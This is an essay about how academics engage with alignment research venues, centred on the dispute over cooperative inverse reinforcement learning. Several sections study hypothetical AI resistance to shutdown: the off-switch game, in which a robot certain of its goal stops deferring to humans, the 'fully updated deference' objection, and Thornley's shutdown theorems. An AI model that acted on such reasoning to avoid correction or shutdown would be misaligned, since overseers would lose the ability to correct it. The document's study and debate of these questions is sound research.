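The founders tried this format at ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. One accepted paper was about updateless decision theory, a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. According to the paper, the first published proofs of one of the theory's central properties appeared only in 2025. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that the theorems needed strong assumptions and that anyone hoping for surprising mathematics might be disappointed. He also explained why the conceptual work could still be valuable to people outside this school of thought.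 A philosopher could tell from his three paragraphs whether the paper was worth a weekend of reading, which is hard to tell from a karma score.

The journal's scope leaves out some academics. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, a submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. The editors welcome economists who work on mechanism design (the study of rules that give people good incentives) and philosophers who work on metaethics. For now, they are unlikely to review papers on cognitive science or on the governance or social effects of AI, which excludes many lawyers. They reject most position essays without review unless the technical or conceptual contribution is strong.

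Authors must also post each manuscript on a recognised preprint server. The journal accepts arXiv, SSRN (which many economists and lawyers use), PhilPapers for philosophy and PsyArXiv for psychology. It makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server forbids, so someone submitting a computer science position paper can explain that arXiv will not take it before acceptance.

The senior editorial board has eight places, and its members include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, whose names may reassure a hiring committee. The journal began by inviting submissions of selected papers, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Its founders hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, but expect to be slower at first.

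The journal's papers are archival, so authors cannot publish the same work in another journal or conference. An academic who submits there gives up the chance to publish that paper somewhere with an established reputation. Authors can reduce the risk by first presenting a shorter version at a workshop or conference, because the journal will consider a substantially expanded version later.

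## Taking part in the debate: the dispute over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

An academic can read, cite and publish alignment research without talking to anyone on the forums. But an academic who wants to dispute a post, or hear objections before writing the next paper, has to join the discussion. The two forums have different rules about who may take part.

### Who may post and comment

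Anyone can open a LessWrong account and start writing, but moderators check a new user's first post or comment before other readers see it. A non-member's text appears on the Alignment Forum only if a member or moderator promotes it from LessWrong.

Forum membership is hard to get. A few years ago, a researcher with conference papers on AI safety complained that he had applied and heard nothing. An administrator explained that the team did not answer applications and almost never invited anyone without a long record of good alignment research. He compared members to journal editors or conference reviewers, and said those positions are also hard for outsiders to get.

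The researcher asked whether his record was good enough. The administrator said it was not, and that the researcher would need more highly relevant papers or excellent references. But he admitted a possible blind spot, because the researcher worked on transparency, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and much of that work appeared in computer science venues that the moderators had not followed closely. An academic's publications may count for little on the forum because nobody there has read them.

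The researcher said he had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference, and discuss it there, than to get a post onto the Alignment Forum. He also expected colleagues to react badly to learning that they had to post first on LessWrong, a site originally about rationality. The administrator advised him to post on LessWrong, wait a day, and then ask the team through the site's chat button, which would get him a yes or no within 24 hours. The administrator received one or two such requests a month and said he could handle ten times as many. He could not promise reasons for a refusal, because explaining every decision would take two or three full-time staff.

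Newcomers also face an informal reading requirement. When the LessWrong team discussed stricter standards for new users, one commenter thought it odd to expect people who study the inside of neural networks to have read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's early essays on reasoning. A team member answered that nearly everyone in alignment had read them when the Alignment Forum began. He still preferred posts about neural networks' inner workings to come from people who had read the essays, but accepted that they could learn the same skills elsewhere. Another user defended a downvote on a newcomer's post by saying its author had not read "pretty basic material" such as the 19,000-word "Risks from Learned Optimization".

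Moderators sometimes protect the people whom forum users criticise. They removed a comment from the Alignment Forum but left it on LessWrong. The comment suggested that anyone who argued a certain way might be too stupid to build anything dangerous. The team said it hoped everybody relevant to alignment would get value from discussing their work on the Alignment Forum.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher now at MIT, had colleagues in the field, and forum users discussed one of his ideas for years, but he chose not to post. About a decade after publishing the idea, he explained why in a five-day public argument on Twitter with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. An edited version on LessWrong is about 27,000 words long, and much of it is about what one 2016 paper claims.

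### A game in which only the human knows the goal

In reinforcement learning, a machine receives a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, and learns behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches a person, assumes that the person is acting more or less optimally, and infers the reward function from the person's behaviour.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues identified two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning directly for alignment. A robot that watches somebody make coffee might learn to want coffee for itself. And a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because the robot never sees where the spare beans are or what to do when something goes wrong.

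They proposed a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a number or set of numbers written θ (theta). The human knows θ, but the robot at first knows only how likely each value is and has to learn more from what the human does. Both get a higher reward if the human teaches and the robot learns, though neither is programmed to do so.

Their example is an office that needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

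Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly more valuable. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that expects this concludes only that θ is below 0.5. If all values were equally likely at the start, its average estimate is now 0.25, and it makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each.

| Human makes | Value of the human's items | Robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
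|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 to send a clearer message and gains 4.10 from what the robot does next. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 × (1 − θ), while the balanced choice is always worth 51, so the balanced choice is better when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Classic inverse reinforcement learning leaves this out because it assumes that people always demonstrate what is best for them at that moment.

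Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations in which a robot learned to navigate a grid from demonstrations by a program standing in for a human. Across 500 randomly chosen reward settings, the robot got better results from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert demonstrations.

They acknowledged that their method for finding the best joint plan assumes somebody can program both players to follow it, which they called "clearly infeasible in reality". *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later reduced the computation required by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell co-wrote both the original paper and this one.

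### When a robot accepts its off switch

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the cooperative game to ask when a robot would let people switch it off. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide.

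Russell illustrates this with a personal assistant that is considering an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. If Alice always approves good plans and rejects bad ones, the options are worth:

Book at once: 10, the average of −40 and +60

Switch off: 0

Ask Alice: 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

There is a 60% chance that the booking is good for Alice, and the good outcomes average 30. In the other 40% of cases, she prevents the loss. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average, 8 more than booking at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human decides rationally, a robot whose goal is to satisfy the human's preferences never does worse by asking, and does better whenever the plan could turn out well or badly given what it knows.

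The proof depends on both conditions, an uncertain robot and a competent human. Suppose the assistant has become certain that the booking is worth exactly 10. Asking a perfect Alice still does no harm, but it gains nothing. A less perfect Alice now makes the robot worse at its job. In one model of human error that the authors use, the chance that she approves is

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where *U* is the value of the plan and β measures how error-prone she is. With *U* = 10 and β = 5, she approves 88% of the time. Asking is then worth 8.8 and booking at once is worth 10, so the robot books without asking. The authors' own illustration is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch.

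### Fully updated deference

Critics at MIRI objected that the robot's uncertainty gives it only a temporary reason to obey the off switch. The robot lets people overrule it because they know something about its goal that it does not, but a capable robot can learn this by watching them. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to obey. The critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, where "updated" means that the robot has taken all the evidence into account and "deference" means letting people overrule it.

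If the robot has learned people's wishes correctly, this may do little harm. The danger is that the robot becomes certain of something false because its designers left the truth out of the possibilities it could consider. One forum writer imagined a machine convinced that its owner loves vanilla ice cream. When the owner begs for chocolate, the machine decides that the owner is embarrassed to have such plain tastes.

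A robot can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander's attempt to explain the dispute to general readers, describes an AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about what that colour is.

Some forum writers think the objection's standard is too demanding. They argue that a machine that really had worked out what people value would do at least as well as the people correcting it, and that no rational agent will forever accept correction from someone it knows is wrong. Others accept the objection but think a machine might learn the narrower wish to remain correctable without first learning all human values.

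The argument, usually called the problem of fully updated deference, takes a while to understand. Alexander wrote that he had struggled with MIRI's article "for a really long time". In *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, a LessWrong reader explained the problem in their own words and asked others to check the explanation.

Whether this objection damages the original idea depends on what the idea was for. As a proposed solution to alignment, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning fails when people need it most, when a powerful machine is confidently wrong. But if it is a framework for stating assumptions and deriving their consequences, the objection is one of those consequences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that a robot's incentive to defer disappears as its uncertainty does. Hadfield-Menell says he always meant it as a framework,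 and that people from LessWrong spent ten years telling him it was not a solution.

### Hadfield-Menell's complaint

Hadfield-Menell began with the experience of an economist who, in the early days of the field, had published a theoretical paper on alignment and posted about it on LessWrong. The paper took the usual form in economics, showing that a certain result follows if certain assumptions hold. According to Hadfield-Menell, commenters only told the economist that the assumptions were false. The economist asked him what the point of engaging was and, as far as he knew, never worked on alignment again. Hadfield-Menell would not name the economist, so nobody else could read the thread.

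He then described how he had become interested in alignment, worked through a "weird jargon-y literature", done careful work, and seen people reject it almost without thinking. He was a graduate student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the time, and easier to reach than Russell, its founder. People came to his lab and stopped him at workshops and conferences to explain that his idea did not solve alignment. He agreed, but most would not believe that he had never claimed it did.

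Hadfield-Menell thought the conversations failed because the people he met assumed that an advanced AI would be perfectly rational and certain of its goal. He told Yudkowsky that alignment probably had no solution under those assumptions. He would have liked researchers to reply that uncertainty about goals was important but not enough, and then to work on how to preserve it.

He guessed that at least four in five professionally trained researchers who try to engage with LessWrong have a similar experience. He based this on his impressions from a decade in the field, and researchers who had a good experience would have had less reason to tell him about it. A few others in the thread agreed, but people who share a grievance are more likely to join a discussion of it.

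### Habryka's reply

Habryka found it absurd to say that LessWrong had dismissed the idea. By his count, the site had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about it. More than five people had worked on it full time for years, which he considered too many. He had read the paper more than five times himself and spent over 50 hours on the subject, including 30 in conversation with Rohin Shah and others. He still doubted that anyone could measure "goal uncertainty" in a modern AI system, or would want to maximise it.

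He also said readers had good reason to think the idea was a proposed solution, because Russell presented it that way. Russell was much better known than his student and had promoted the approach in talks and in a book for general readers. Habryka quoted a claim from Russell's group that a machine has a positive incentive to allow people to switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". The theorem also requires a human who decides well enough, so a reader who knew only the quoted claim would think the result was stronger than it is.

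Habryka searched LessWrong for five or ten minutes and found no comments by Hadfield-Menell, who confirmed that he had never commented there. Habryka thought it strange to blame a website for conversations that happened elsewhere. He argued that if Hadfield-Menell had explained his view in a comment, people would have answered in depth and quickly changed their minds.

Habryka added that academic publishing treats outsiders far worse. A newcomer sends a paper to a journal, hears nothing for six months or more, and then receives a private rejection for confusing reasons. He described trying to publish on existential risk before 2022 as "absolute hell". Esben Kran, an AI safety researcher who sympathised with both sides, thought this description was fair for neuroscience but not for machine learning, where authors can get detailed feedback within about a month. The final decision at NeurIPS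 takes closer to four months, which is still faster than the six or more in Habryka's example.

### What counts as the idea

Hadfield-Menell thought that other researchers should judge a published paper on its own, by the claims and evidence in it, and that if one of its authors later exaggerates in a book, critics should blame the book. He pointed to anonymous review, in which referees don't know who wrote a paper, as proof that his field takes this principle seriously.

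Habryka said he judges an idea by everything available, including the authors' books, talks and tweets, and that academics do too. Tim Hua, another participant, agreed that people should judge a paper by its contents but said economists certainly do not ignore who wrote it. Andrew Critch, who wrote the post rating research fields by their relevance to existential safety, guessed that about 25% of LessWrong users read the way Habryka does, while Habryka put the figure above 95%.

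Both approaches are reasonable, but for different questions. Habryka's defence mostly concerns whether to fund more work on the idea, and anyone deciding that should consider what its most famous advocate says it can do. Hadfield-Menell's complaint is mostly about people telling a graduate student that his theorem is wrong, which they should do only if they have read it.

The texts are less clear than Hadfield-Menell suggests. In their abstract, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a "formal definition" of the alignment problem, and later they call it a framework. But they also announce an algorithm in the abstract, and they finish by recommending machines that "provably converge to the right purpose", which a reader could take as a proposed solution. A related paper from the following year, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), also says that the game formalises the problem, but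 in a section whose title begins "Solving Value Alignment".

Hadfield-Menell thought anyone past the first year of a doctorate would understand the word "framework" correctly. Habryka's experience is evidence against this, because after his 50 hours he still had not seen what Hadfield-Menell wanted people to do with the idea. During the Twitter argument, he talked to Daniel Filan, a former member of Russell's group, who showed him something he had missed in the off-switch paper. Habryka then said he preferred the new interpretation, though he did not expect to love it either.

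Hadfield-Menell's best written evidence came from a 2018 workshop article by Ryan Carey, which Habryka had offered as an example of serious engagement. Carey's introduction gave the impression that an earlier paper by Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli had assumed the robot's model of human preferences was correct. In their abstract, however, they say they examined what happens when the model is wrong. Carey's mistake was about a paper, not Russell's book, so Habryka's main explanation does not cover it.

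### What other researchers saw

Lawrence Chan is the most useful source because he criticised both sides. He had been a doctoral student in Russell's group and remembered Hadfield-Menell explaining the framework interpretation to him in about 2017. He thought the typical LessWrong commenter had not read the paper, or had read it only after hearing that it was wrong, and that such people decide most of the votes. He also criticised MIRI for treating the work uncharitably, in person and in writing.

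But academics misread it too. Chan recalled referees harshly criticizing one of the group's framework papers because they treated it as an algorithm paper. He remembered others complaining that a paper contained no new algorithm and asking what it contributed. He called the rate at which referees understood the distinction "embarrassingly low". Even some members of Russell's group used the idea as a method for making AI safe, and Chan considered the 2018 paper by Malik and colleagues closer to an algorithm paper.

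Published papers partly support him. *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2023) introduces the work as "a novel algorithm" for the alignment problem. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) correctly describes it as a formal definition, then refers to "this solution" in the next sentence. In game theory, a solution can mean a way of playing the game, so the second example may be harmless.

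The correct interpretation was also already on the forum. Shah had written in his sequence on value learning that the idea was "not meant to be a blueprint for a value-aligned AI system", and had linked to an interview in which Hadfield-Menell said much the same. Habryka's claim that nobody had written this view down was therefore too strong. Chan thought that Shah's need to spell it out showed how common the misunderstanding was. A newcomer could have found the explanation by searching the forum, but only if they already suspected that the usual account was wrong.

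Michael Cohen has argued that forum comments cannot replace peer review, but he did post his work on LessWrong. He had designed a theoretical agent and proved that it would regard human extinction as the worst possible outcome. Readers objected that nobody could run such an agent, that it needed too much data, and that the proof assumed the agent could already represent the true state of the world. Cohen agreed that these were problems but was dismayed that so few people wondered whether they could be overcome. He suspected that readers resisted a result that would make them less pessimistic.

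Cohen added that nobody had been rude to him and that he felt awkward complaining about a lack of interest. Habryka thought the paper's density was a better explanation, since equally dense papers with gloomy conclusions also attract few readers. He offered to try to write a more accessible presentation. A quiet comment thread fits both explanations. Comparing the attention paid to optimistic and pessimistic papers of similar difficulty would help tell the explanations apart, but nobody in the thread had done so.

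Jan Kulveit gave a publicly checkable example, a post he had helped write. It argued that several alignment problems, such as those between people and AI and those between groups of people, might interact strongly. Yudkowsky's reply began "Just to state the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise". Kulveit complained that Yudkowsky had not seriously considered what would follow if his assumption were true. Habryka agreed that the tone was bad, but thought Yudkowsky had addressed the argument. Habryka also accepted what he considered a more accurate version of the complaint, that leading users too often call something obvious or known to be false in order to put people down.

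Experienced users had apparently disliked the reply too. Its score on the Alignment Forum was only 1 before Kulveit linked to it on Twitter, so several of them must have voted against it. But a post's author still has to read such a comment, even if its score is low.

Kulveit argued that people on both sides were talking about different groups. Active LessWrong users as a whole hold varied views and often criticise the site themselves. A smaller core around MIRI has more uniform beliefs, and a third group adopts the core's opinions. He thought Hadfield-Menell's criticisms were mostly wrong about the first group and most accurate about the third. An academic who posts on the site cannot choose which group will reply.

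Critch went to work at Berkeley in 2017 partly because he had spent years correcting the same misreadings. He thought LessWrong had become less unwelcoming in the previous two years or so. Habryka now intervened less in technical arguments, and comments had separate agreement votes. But he warned academics that if they write that something would help, they will be told it is not enough, and other readers may not point out that they never said it was. His remedy was to open each post with a notice that the proposal will not save the world by itself, which he estimated would prevent about 75% of these replies.

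His impression of improvement is no better measured than Hadfield-Menell's figure of four in five. But he shares the original complaint and has kept posting, so he has more recent experience of the site than Hadfield-Menell.

### The price of a clarifying post

Chan thought that about 25 hours of work could have made the discussion much better. He wanted somebody to apply the framework to alignment proposals that forum users already cared about, such as Christiano's iterated amplification. In his experience, readers ignore the claim that something is a framework until they see somebody use it. Habryka restated the estimate as 20 to 30 hours and guessed that a LessWrong post of moderate length would have started the discussion that Hadfield-Menell wanted.

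Hadfield-Menell was sure he had spent about as long explaining the idea in person as Habryka had spent studying it, or around 50 hours. At half an hour per conversation, that is 100 conversations, or ten a year for a decade. A post that took 25 hours to write would have had to prevent 50 of them to save as much time as it took, or 70 if he had also spent ten hours answering comments.

In hindsight, the post looks worth writing. But in 2016, Hadfield-Menell could not have known how long the arguments would continue, and a doctoral student gets no credit towards an academic job for a forum post. He would have had to do all the work within a few weeks, without knowing whether commenters would be any more receptive than visitors to his lab. Shah's explanation had not ended the misunderstanding either.

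Somebody else could have written the post, since anyone may explain another person's work on a forum. Chan regretted not doing so, but by the time he thought of drafting something in 2022, he felt the moment had passed. He also said that expecting either Hadfield-Menell or the LessWrong team to fix the problem alone would have been a "brutal ask". The post would have helped everybody who misunderstood the paper, but no single person had enough reason to spend the 25 hours on it.

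### Forum, private conversation and Twitter

Hadfield-Menell never posted on LessWrong, so his story doesn't show how its users would have treated him. Kulveit's and Cohen's experiences are better evidence about the forum itself. One got a condescending reply from a famous user and the other met with indifference, but neither reported having the same argument for anything like ten years. The forum's reputation still deterred Hadfield-Menell. He had seen how people there answered other academics, and judged that taking part would exhaust him.

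The repeated arguments happened in private, and an open forum might have helped. Each visitor to the lab arrived without having heard his answer to the previous one. In a comment thread, he could have answered once and sent everyone else a link. Habryka himself said that in-person debate is often poor and that writing in public improves it. But the visitors had learned the misreading from a community that shares a forum, so the forum probably helped to spread it too.

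Twitter caused problems of its own. Short replies split into separate threads, and readers said they had missed important parts. On the third day, Hadfield-Menell claimed that Habryka approved of deliberately misinterpreting the work, which Habryka had not said. Habryka had told him, "I am not here to make you feel welcome", and Hadfield-Menell took this as an admission. When another user said that companies don't use this kind of work to train today's models, Hadfield-Menell told them they were not a serious person.

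Habryka eventually spent more than an hour writing a long summary, the most conciliatory message in the exchange. In it he accepted that Hadfield-Menell's own view of the idea had received little attention and that many people had probably made some kind of mistake. But the summary opened by disputing Hadfield-Menell's account of academic norms, and Hadfield-Menell said he would not read the rest. Habryka then insulted him.

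Hadfield-Menell said afterwards that he had wanted one of these arguments to happen in public so others could see what they were like. He still thought LessWrong had promise, but said such experiences affected how often he cited it and whether he recommended it to his students. Critch encouraged him to build an AI tool that would help users respond to ideas more fairly, and gave it about a 15% chance of becoming a LessWrong feature. Hadfield-Menell offered an hour a week for four to six weeks if someone else did most of the work.

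## What researchers from other disciplines report

Hadfield-Menell already worked on alignment when he decided to stay off LessWrong. Researchers from more distant fields have described their experiences in interviews, essays, papers and forum comments. Seven such accounts come from mathematics, neuroscience, physics, philosophy and computational linguistics. Most cover what the researcher read first, what open writing made easier or harder, where the researcher published, and whether they stayed.

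### Three researchers who brought a theory with them

Daniel Murfet was an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne and later helped to announce the Alignment Journal. In an interview on LessWrong, he said he read Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence when it came out and found it underwhelming. He had also read some of Yudkowsky's posts, but neither the book nor the posts made much difference to his work. Technical papers then convinced him that deep learning improves predictably as models grow, but for a while he thought mostly about what this meant for mathematics.

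Murfet said he was "jolted" by a free essay by Gwern on the scaling of neural networks. Gwern pointed out that academics judge the cost of training a large model by academic budgets, although it is tiny compared with the cost of a chemical plant. Murfet realised he had been making this mistake.

Murfet, a professor, could have paid for Gwern's essay if it had not been free. His bigger problem was that almost every mathematician he knew thought deep learning was a fad, and most thought he was insane when he told them about scaling. A mathematics journal would be very unlikely to publish the essay, so open publishing probably reached an established academic whom his discipline's journals would not have reached. But Murfet also credited one of his students, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, with getting him to read the alignment literature.

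His research came from an academic book by Sumio Watanabe on singular learning theory. As Murfet explained in Filan's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), this is a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics with assumptions weak enough to cover neural networks. Classical theory usually assumes that a model's parameters have one best setting, with the error rising around it like the sides of a bowl. But suppose a model multiplies two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the right answer is always zero. The model is perfect whenever either number is zero, so the best settings form two crossing lines.

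The difference affects what share of settings are good solutions. If *a* and *b* each range from −1 to 1, the squared error (*ab*)² is below 0.0001 for about 5.6% of all settings. For an ordinary bowl, *a*² + *b*², the share is about 0.008%. Watanabe's theory relates this kind of geometry to how a model learns. Murfet had picked up the book years earlier but understood it only after he had thought about scaling. He still had to read it, even with the forums.

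Murfet has published on both arXiv and LessWrong, and AXRP's notes for his episode list arXiv papers and a LessWrong post as the main research discussed. According to his MATS profile, he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation. In a forum comment, he argued that alignment work was unlikely to speed up by several orders of magnitude without drawing in many existing academics and their students.

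He told his LessWrong interviewer that a phenomenon common to many kinds of learning machine would attract other mathematicians. He said people who work on string theory would not drop it for a puzzle about one architecture. The Alignment Journal's editors apply a similar test to submissions.

Adam Shai and Paul Riechers also brought computational mechanics, a theory from another field. Filan (2024) interviewed them about Simplex, the research organisation they founded, in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*. The theory grew out of physics and describes what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. It treats two histories as equivalent if they lead to the same predictions.

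Suppose a hidden machine is in state A or state B. It prints a 0 with probability 80% in A and 20% in B. After each symbol, it stays in the same state with probability 90%. An observer who starts undecided and sees a 0 should be 80% confident that the machine was in A. Allowing for a possible switch lowers this to 74%, and a second 0 raises it to about 92%. The observer can now forget both digits and keep only the 92%.

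Shai and Riechers found evidence that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, keeps track of such beliefs when it is trained only to predict the next symbol. They first presented the result in a LessWrong post, and a paper on it later appeared at NeurIPS.

Shai was finishing a postdoctoral position in neuroscience, training rats on simple tasks, when ChatGPT came out. He had expected intelligent behaviour to depend on complicated biological details, and found it emotionally difficult to learn from a much simpler design that he was wrong. Forum posts then helped him engage with alignment research. While still doing experiments, he commented on one post to thank its author for making his gut concerns about alignment research more concrete. He wrote under another that such posts made it easier to keep up with progress.

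Riechers, a theoretical physicist, already worked on computational mechanics and had long considered neural networks unprincipled. Image generators and ChatGPT unsettled him, but he thought he had nothing to contribute. A stranger, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, emailed him to say that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers thought Gietelink Oldenziel sounded like a crazy person, and explained that the idea wouldn't work because the theory concerned systems that change over time, whereas a transformer passes information in one direction. Further conversation persuaded him that the relevant change happens as the model reads through a text.

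Shai had met the same man at a rationality event he had not been invited to. The three of them and another researcher, Sarah Marzen, eventually began working together. Filan said this was the second episode of his podcast in which an email from Gietelink Oldenziel had been crucial.

Riechers was about to take a post in Spain that would have led to tenure, but he joined MATS instead. The people who suggested it had warned that it might be too junior for him, but he valued being surrounded by people who knew machine learning. Shai spent six months as an affiliate of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. Both men praised the PIBBSS staff for offering help. They have reason to speak well of the programme, which supported them while they set up Simplex, but the help they describe came from people rather than texts. MATS now lists them as joint mentors.

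Their account includes few complaints, though Shai did notice a difference in standards. In a discussion of one AI paper, he asked whether it included shuffle controls, in which researchers scramble the data and repeat the analysis. If the pattern is still there, the method would probably have found one in any data. He said this check was extremely standard in other disciplines but not in AI research. His criticism applies to conference papers as much as posts, and he made it in a public comment that other readers could use.

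### Two philosophers and decision theory

Elliott Thornley wrote mostly about the moral importance of future generations before he moved to AI. He was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford and a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He now describes himself as a philosopher who has switched to AI safety full-time. He joined one of the forum's longest-running arguments with a comment he noted was two weeks late.

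The argument was about whether advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Defenders of this view rely on coherence arguments, which hold that agents who don't behave this way can be led into choices that leave them worse off by their own standards. One condition for maximising expected utility is completeness, which means that given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

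Thornley uses ice cream to show what completeness rules out. A person might have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If the person were exactly indifferent between pistachio and mint, they should prefer mint with chips to pistachio. This person could supposedly end up worse off by swapping mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, but someone who remembers what they gave up can refuse the second swap.

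This matters for the off-switch problem. A MIRI paper from the 2010s on correctable AI covered only agents that maximise expected utility, and Thornley thinks the reasons for that restriction are weak. If an agent's preferences need not be complete, a designer could try to train one that has no preference between a shorter run and a longer one. Such an agent would not give up anything to delay being switched off. Thornley therefore found, in a standard tool of academic philosophy, a reason to doubt one of the forum's more pessimistic conclusions.

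On the forum, he could put his objection to people who believed the argument. He also wrote for academic readers. The Center for AI Safety lists *There are no Coherence Theorems* and *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems* as his research. He still posts and answers objections on LessWrong.

Thornley considered working on larger questions, such as the nature of good philosophical reasoning, but decided against it. He explained in a comment that each question would take at least ten papers' worth of careful reading to understand and probably a book to answer, and that other philosophers would still disagree. Open publishing does not reduce the reading required. He also saw little interest in such work among AI researchers.

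Another of his comments supports the informal style. After reading about analogies that had helped the mathematician Terence Tao but never appeared in his papers, Thornley suggested that academics can be penalised for good explanations, because an idea explained very well looks obvious and reviewers are then more likely to reject the paper. Forum authors can include such analogies without that worry.

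Wolfgang Schwarz, also a philosopher, works on decision theory but never moved into alignment. He refereed a manuscript by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal and later published an edited version of his report on his blog as *On Functional Decision Theory*. In it, he calls many of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts "gems" but says he has always struggled with Yudkowsky's writing on decision theory, the subject Schwarz knows best.

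Under functional decision theory, an agent considers what would follow if the theory itself recommended each option. In one example, a player can take one or both of two transparent boxes. The first always contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if a predictor expected the player to take only the second box, and is otherwise empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who always take only the second box average $990,000, while people who always take both average $11,000 (0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000).

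Yudkowsky and Soares recommend taking one box. Schwarz recommends taking both, because the player can see what is in the boxes and always gets $1,000 more that way. He accepts that agents who follow the new theory may do better over a lifetime in some environments, but denies that this settles which choice is rational once the player is facing the boxes.

He thought the manuscript made a significant point but was unclear, argued badly in places and overlooked earlier work. He did not fault it for failing to convince him, since he says the published papers he reads rarely do. The manuscript did not mention similar proposals by the philosophers David Gauthier and Justin Fisher. It also required agents to suppose that a mathematical function gives an answer it does not give. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so this supposition would imply both that the box is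 full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares had acknowledged this as an open problem.

Schwarz recommended major revisions, but the manuscript had already been through one round, and the editors rejected it. He insists that they did not reject it for being by outsiders, and adds that top philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. Putting forum ideas into a journal manuscript did not make them easy for Schwarz to assess. The authors still had to connect the theory to work he already knew.

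Schwarz's report then reached LessWrong, where the comments on it give a fair idea of what an academic can expect. One reader protested that articles on Arbital had already answered all of this, which is little help to a referee who has only the manuscript. Another wrote that mainstream philosophers were "nearly incapable" of noticing the assumption behind Schwarz's objection, and then offered a long explanation that many forum users admired. A third replied that the explanation depended on an unusual view about whether a person in a hypothetical situation exists, which the manuscript neither stated nor defended. This reader argued that it was premature to blame the philosophers for being rigid.

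*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* also rebuts Schwarz's arguments point by point. Schwarz joined the forum discussion and conceded that he should not have called the theory's advice "insane" in one of his three cases, but he maintained that the theory was an unfinished sketch. A confidential report would not have drawn this public criticism or led him to correct himself.

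Other academic decision theorists have rarely joined the discussion publicly. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a later forum post, mentions one exception and is meant to add another public response. Its author posted it rather than delay further, and warned readers that there would probably be no time to answer comments.

### A discipline that already had the subject

Language researchers had a different problem, because many were already studying what happens inside language models when a group from outside their discipline began doing the same on the forums. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) tell this history from the older group's point of view. They describe a community rather than their own careers, though both work in the field.

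Researchers in natural language processing were publishing on the inner workings of their models by 2016, and started a workshop on the subject in 2018. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, later coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work on image models from the usual method, which highlighted the pixels that most affected a model's answer. When he and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, researchers in natural language processing were already using similar methods.

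Until mid-2023, the newcomers mostly shared their work on blogs and forums, in chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. They rarely used arXiv or academic venues, and some opposed publication because they feared it would help people build more dangerous systems. Many language researchers did not know this community existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the newcomers may have thought academics who stayed off the forums were not interested.

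Free posts didn't help people who didn't know where to find them. The older researchers eventually noticed the newcomers' work and complained on social media that it repeated theirs. One joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". A popular guide to the new field credited activation patching to a 2022 paper. This technique copies part of a network's internal activity from one run to another to see whether the output changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two papers from 2020.

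Losing the older literature also meant losing the lessons from its mistakes. In probing, researchers train a small program to predict some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's internal activity. Early studies lacked proper baselines, so they sometimes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network. Language researchers had spent years learning to avoid this mistake. A newcomer whose reading list began in 2021 could easily miss that lesson, and would then need the kind of control that Shai looked for.

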